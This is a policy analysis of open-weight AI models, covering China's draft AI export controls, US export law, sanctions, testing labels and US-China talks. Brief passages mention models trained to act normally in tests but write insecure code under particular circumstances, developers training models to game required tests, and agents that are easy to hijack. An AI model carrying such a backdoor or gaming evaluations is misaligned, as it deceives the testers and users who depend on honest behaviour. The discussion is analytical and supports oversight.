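Researchers have fewer alternatives to open weights. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds that open-weight models made up 59.3% of the model families used in scientific papers that worked with more than one family. In papers that used only one, Chinese families accounted for 60.5% of the open-weight choices. Many of these researchers could have used an API, but testing how long safeguards survive retraining requires a model to retrain, so most of the evidence that open weights are hard to protect depends on access to them.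 Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study offensive hacking find it much harder than defensive researchers to get special access to closed models.

The privacy benefit is hardest to replace for organisations that can't legally send their records elsewhere, but an organisation that runs its own copy of the model must also protect the server and install updates itself.

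Poorer countries benefit from open weights, but unevenly. AI Singapore built Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages, on Alibaba's weights, which spared it the cost of training a base model. But Singapore is rich and has the engineers to do this. Bengio and colleagues estimate that across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, fewer than 10% of people use AI. Alibaba also sells Qwen through its own cloud in Southeast Asia and Africa, and those customers depend on a Chinese company instead of an American one.

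### Small models and large ones

Many of these benefits, including translation and work with private records, need only a small model. So do some of the most common harms.

| Harm | Model it needs | Who could still intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and fraud | Small language model on a laptop | Email services, banks, police |
| Intimate images without consent | Image generator on a home computer | Websites that carry the images, police |
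| Long attacks on company networks | Large model such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 | Hosts, companies that rent out servers, the target's own defenders |
| New exploits for well-defended software | Large model such as GLM-5.3 | The same companies, and developers who fix the flaws |

Another open release probably adds little to the harms that need only a small model. Thousands of suitable models without safeguards are already public, and 41% of the modified models and copies that 10a Labs counted have between 3 and 8 billion weights. Fraudsters could still use the existing models if the next Qwen model were withheld, but they would miss out on an improvement, which might matter for languages that older models write badly.

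A large open model is more likely to add to misuse, because few models already available for download can do the same work. It is also harder to use in secret, because most attackers who want GLM-5.2 or V4-Pro will pay a company to run it, and that company can monitor requests and close accounts much as Anthropic can. Price will not stop them. Commey cites UK AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attack attempt on a simulated network would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

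When developers publish a model's weights, they give up an opportunity to catch misuse. Companies that host the model can look for it instead, but they have little obligation to. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosts to pay but not to monitor their users. Attackers can also avoid these hosts by renting bare servers, whose owner sees only that someone is using the chips.

The opportunity may also be temporary. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, as much smaller models became able to do the same work. If smaller models gain hacking ability in a similar way, attacks that now need a rented server will eventually run on attackers' own hardware, where hosts can't see them.

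## China's draft export rules and the American response

A government's best chance to limit the misuse of an open-weight model comes before the developer publishes the weights. For most of the strongest open-weight models, only China's government has that chance. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the country's largest and most capable models. The draft would make it harder to give unpublished weights to a foreign company but would barely restrict publishing them.

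### What Beijing wants from open weights, and what worries it

Xi Jinping set out the official position in July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, calling AI a new engine of economic growth and urging countries to encourage open source and sharing. At the conference, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set up to help developing countries catch up in AI. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Beijing also created to offer poorer countries resources before Washington proposed an alternative. A bank takes a long time to finance a project, but anyone could already download the Chinese models.

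Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries which adopt the models will naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules". The influence may be weaker than he expects. An MIT licence doesn't oblige anyone to follow Chinese standards, and a government that dislikes Qwen can retrain it or switch to another downloadable model.

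Open weights also fit Beijing's idea of national security, since ministries can run them offline. A closed Chinese model would keep data in China and allow oversight, but its developer could still cut off the service.

Other Chinese scholars worry about losing control of published models. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May, Gu Lingyun of Beijing University warned that nobody can track published weights once people modify them and pass them on. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of control. Developers would only have to file paperwork for basic models, while frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment. Companies would generally not publish technology central to national security. Huang Li wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any that could help find flaws in computer systems.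 Taken literally, the list would have covered GLM-5.3, which Zhipu trained to find such flaws.

Officials seemed more concerned about losing technology to rivals than about misuse. In early July, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials at the meetings raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. The two concerns call for different rules, because a government can protect an advantage just by controlling what foreigners receive, but to prevent misuse it has to consider what a model could do in anyone's hands, including those of criminals in China.

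### What the draft would restrict

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology jointly published the draft (商务部, 2026). The draft would add 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power to a catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Companies could not export the 14 banned technologies and would need a licence to export the 26 restricted ones.

荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, describes the thresholds for large models. A model's core technology would become restricted if it met any one of them:

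- at least 10²⁶ FLOP of computation
- at least 2 trillion weights
- a place among the world's ten most capable models

The compute threshold would catch few Chinese models by itself. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about a tenth of that amount, and Qwen3-Max took about a seventh. Kimi K3 uses about 103 billion weights for each token, so to reach the threshold in pre-training it would need:

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 103 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

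That is about five times as much text as DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. A dense model with 2 trillion weights would reach the threshold after only about 8 trillion tokens. The limit on total weights therefore matters more in China, where developers short of chips favour very large mixture-of-experts models.

| Model | Total weights | Threshold it meets | Weights already public? |
|---|---|---|---|
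| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Size | Yes |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 2.4 trillion | Size | Yes |
| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | More than 2 trillion | Size | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Top ten, according to 荣 | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | Top ten, if it qualifies | Yes |

Because the ministries exempt technology that is already public, only ERNIE 5.0 among these would need a licence before Baidu could transfer it abroad.

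None of the thresholds measures danger directly. GLM-5.3 is much smaller than Kimi K3 but better at building exploits. A top-ten rule would at least follow ability, but it requires an agreed ranking. A model could also drop out of the top ten because competitors released better ones, even though it was no less dangerous than before.

The draft would also ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find vulnerabilities. In a separate statement, 商务部 (2026) warned that malicious groups could use the malicious-code technology to attack critical infrastructure and government systems.

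The proposed ban's scope depends on whether these entries cover general models or only purpose-built tools. It would have stopped Zhipu from publishing GLM-5.3 if the model counted as malicious-code technology. Most strong programming models can write some malware, so a broad interpretation would stop Chinese companies from publishing nearly all of them. The ministry has promised that the vast majority of AI technology will remain free to export, which makes the narrower interpretation more likely. Under that interpretation, the ban would not cover a general model that can hack as well as a purpose-built tool.

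The draft would also ban exports of large models trained on "core data", a legal category for information vital to national security and the economy. It would restrict models of any size trained on less sensitive "important data".

Much of the rest is meant to keep valuable technology in China. The ministries would restrict exports of advanced AI chip design, technology for linking very large clusters, and agents that meet certain performance thresholds, such as reliably dividing a job into at least 20 subtasks or choosing among at least 200 outside tools. Companies could not export high-performing agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.

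荣 traces this concern partly to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least $2 billion, but Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026. Under the draft, a company would have to comply with the export rules before selling control of such technology to a foreign buyer. This requirement would protect China's investment in AI but do little to prevent misuse.

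### Registration since 16 October

The ministries accepted comments on the draft until 15 November, but registering exports became compulsory on 16 October and will remain so until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register before it sells a listed technology to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad or passes control of it to a foreign owner. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the requirement also covers exports already under way.

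Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is covered, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). They have to state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value of the export. These requirements suit a sale to one foreign company better than a public release, which could reach anyone. The main items that 商务部 lists do not include safety tests or an assessment of what someone could do with the model after removing its refusals, so officials may learn that a release is coming without learning how dangerous it is.

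DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV. The post reports that both companies then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, but it does not name the models. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, translates the same passage as saying that the companies had "obtained" the rights to do both. That makes registration sound like approval, but the announcement only requires companies to register before exporting. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions. If the post is accurate, DeepSeek was still publishing models the same week it reportedly raised $15 billion.

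Moonshot probably had to register Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published on 4 November, nineteen days after registration began. The exemption for public technology would not have covered the weights before their release. The model would meet the size threshold if it has as many weights as K3. It was also behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index at launch, which would put it in the top ten on that ranking.

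The post about DeepSeek and MiniMax came out too early to show whether Moonshot did so. The timing of the release doesn't settle it either, because Moonshot published the weights about two weeks after launching K3.1 Pro but had taken 11 days with K3 in July, before the procedure existed. The same question will arise when Zhipu publishes GLM-5.4, if that model ranks high enough.

### Why public release remains easy

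财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that companies could get automatic licences to publish future models, even very large ones. The ministry says the aim is to encourage open source. The table shows how the rules would treat a restricted model if the ministries adopted the draft unchanged.

| How foreign users get the model | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | No licence |
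| As a lightweight version on their own device | No licence |
| From weights that are already public | No licence |
| From newly published weights | Automatic licence |
| From the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
| From unpublished weights installed on another company's servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

These rules slightly favour closed models for a developer with plenty of chips. Such a developer can sell API access worldwide without a licence and avoid the risk that officials will object to a release. A developer that is short of chips can't serve all those customers itself, so it has more reason to accept the paperwork and publish its weights.

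Other ways of using foreign chips are harder. A Chinese company could open its own data centre abroad, and Beijing might give it an automatic licence. But it would generally also need an American licence for advanced chips under Washington's November rule on remote access. It could instead give unpublished weights to a foreign cloud company under contract. For a restricted model, that would require an ordinary Chinese licence, which officials could refuse.

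The draft therefore makes it easier to give weights to everyone than to one identified foreign company. This is strange as safety policy, because a cloud company can at least monitor its customers, but it makes more sense as industrial policy. A secret transfer could benefit one foreign competitor, whereas a public release also benefits Chinese companies and advances Beijing's plans for influence abroad.

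The ministry promises that exporters with automatic licences can proceed almost as soon as they apply. Speed matters because models become outdated quickly. K3's weights were Moonshot's newest for 100 days before K3.1 Pro replaced them. A one-day procedure would have taken up 1% of that time, and a 60-day review 60%. Beijing could therefore discourage publication without banning it, by processing the licences more slowly.

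玉渊谭天 reports that officials consulted leading AI companies before publishing the draft and adjusted some technical limits. Lawyers who took part said companies now wanted clearer operating instructions. The consultation may help explain why the draft is milder than Chen's proposal. In August, Cheung and Wang expected frontier models to face a security review, but an automatic licence is much less demanding. If a released model contributed to a serious attack in China, the ministries could add a review without creating a new system.

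### Why American law exempts published weights

The American Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, applied to the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the Chinese draft. The Commerce Department exempted published weights because it judged that the best open-weight models were less powerful than the best closed ones, and that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being. The exemption was also consistent with existing export law, which generally does not cover information that anyone can obtain.

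The new administration rescinded the framework in May 2025 mainly because of its other provisions, which divided the world into tiers and limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The Commerce Department said the framework would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries. The decision was therefore not a considered judgement that exporting closed weights was safe.

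The case for the exemption is weaker now than in January 2025, when no downloadable model could do anything like the exploit work that GLM-5.3 can. But withdrawing the exemption would stop only American companies from publishing weights, and the strongest open weights come from China. Withdrawing it could also violate the First Amendment, because American courts have treated computer code as speech.

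The US government has also tried to restrict access to hosted models. Chan (2026) reports in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that the Commerce Department asked Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted the restriction. The Chinese draft does not restrict hosted access. The difference reflects what each country has to protect, since the best American models are available only through hosted services, while China's leading developers publish their models' weights.

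### Sanctions and bans by country of origin

Cheung and Wang write that Washington has no legal tool for controlling published weights. It can still punish the companies that publish them, but the effect depends on the sanction. Zhipu has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025, so American companies need a licence to sell it controlled technology. The listing doesn't stop Americans from downloading GLM models or paying Zhipu for access, and the company still earns revenue in the United States.

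The Treasury's blocking sanctions go further because they generally forbid Americans to do any business with a company. Imposing them on Moonshot would end its revenue-sharing deals with American cloud companies, and the lost income could make it harder for Moonshot to train its next model. The sanctions might not make it illegal to download Kimi K3, because the main law behind them exempts informational materials. That exemption supports Peter Harrell's doubts about whether the government could restrict downloads.

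According to Cheung and Wang, the debate in Washington had turned by July 2026 to banning open-weight models by country of origin. One precedent dates from 2024, when the Commerce Department prohibited the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus programs in the United States, under powers meant to protect American technology from foreign adversaries.

The best argument for a ban is that customers can't fully inspect the models they run. A developer could train a model to behave normally in tests but write insecure code in particular circumstances, and nobody knows how to rule this out by examining the weights. The danger is greatest when an agent has access to a power company's network or a government's records. A model can also endanger its users without anyone intending it, as CAISI showed when it found that agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were much easier to hijack.

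That argument supports a ban in sensitive systems better than a ban for everyone. Criminals would ignore a general ban and could download the weights from servers outside the United States. Legitimate users would be more likely to obey, including researchers who test Chinese models and companies responding to a break-in, as Hugging Face was. A general ban might therefore reduce defensive use more than misuse.

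Regulators would also have to decide when a modified model no longer counts as Chinese. Most newly adapted models on Hugging Face start from Chinese ones. A ban on only the original releases would be easy to avoid, because an American company could retrain Qwen slightly and publish it under another name. If the ban covered every model derived from them, it would apply to thousands of American and European projects, including ones whose makers had removed the behaviour that worried regulators.

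### Testing, labelling and legal protection

A label that gave only a model's country of origin would be easy to produce and would help customers who wanted to avoid Chinese models, but it would not show how well a model resists hijacking or builds exploits. Labels could instead give test results, including what the model can do after someone removes its refusals. American and Chinese models would then have to meet the same standard, and a cloud company could use the results to decide how closely to monitor each one.

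Governments can do much of this without the developer's help once the weights are public. The account 玉渊谭天 makes a similar argument for open weights, that testing a model costs far less than training one and that publication lets more institutions examine it. The account speaks for a government that favours open release, but its argument is reasonable. Japan's AI Safety Institute, for example, spent less than $700 on its ExploitBench run with GLM-5.3.

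The institute's first, misleading result also shows that a label would be only as reliable as the test behind it. Developers might train their models to do well on the required tests. If testing starts after publication, testers can warn users and hosts about a bad result but cannot undo the release. They need the weights in advance to influence the decision to publish. Washington could require American developers to share weights before release, but it would have to persuade Chinese developers to do so.

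Another option is to encourage American companies to publish better open-weight models. A legal safe harbour would protect developers who met certain conditions from lawsuits over what strangers did with their weights. Its supporters can argue that people will use open-weight models anyway, so it's better if the best ones come from companies that American regulators can inspect. Defenders would also have an alternative to sending private data to an API or installing a Chinese model.

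American companies may have reasons other than fear of lawsuits for withholding their weights. Google and OpenAI make money by charging for their best models, and a legal safe harbour would not change that. Amazon published its Ergo model without one, although Ergo was well behind the best closed models. If a safe harbour did persuade companies to release their weights, it could shorten the lag between closed and open models and leave defenders less time to prepare.

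A safe harbour's effect on safety would depend on its conditions. If every developer qualified, the law would remove a reason to be careful without requiring anything in return. A stricter version could protect only companies that tried to make their own model dangerous before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and found that it stayed below a published limit. Small developers would need help paying for these tests, or the protection would mainly benefit companies that could already afford a lawsuit.

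### Talks with Beijing

Only Beijing can delay a Chinese release before the weights are public, which is the best reason for the United States to negotiate with it. The two governments have already agreed that humans should stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they also set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The Chinese Commerce Ministry's concern about malicious code is another shared interest, since criminals could use GLM-5.3 against Chinese companies as easily as American ones.

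A modest agreement could require each government to warn the other before a company publishes a model with unusually strong hacking skills. Beijing already gets notice of some releases through its registration procedure, and it could pass the information on if developers also had to submit test results. Even two weeks' warning would help both countries prepare their most important networks.

A joint limit on publication would do more, but it would be much harder to agree on. The United States would give up little, because its strongest models are mostly closed. China would have to hold back the models that attract foreign customers to its companies and help it keep its promises to developing countries. Beijing would probably want something in return, and access to American chips is an obvious candidate. If a shortage of chips makes Chinese companies more willing to publish weights, as Moonshot's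 position suggests, selling them more chips could also reduce the pressure to publish.

American officials would have to weigh that benefit against helping Chinese developers train stronger models. They would also need a way to check that Beijing was enforcing the limit. They would soon notice if a developer published weights in breach of it, but by then anyone could have copied them. An agreement would work best if both governments used the same methods to test models before release. Each would then have to show the other some of its most capable systems, or at least trust the other's results.
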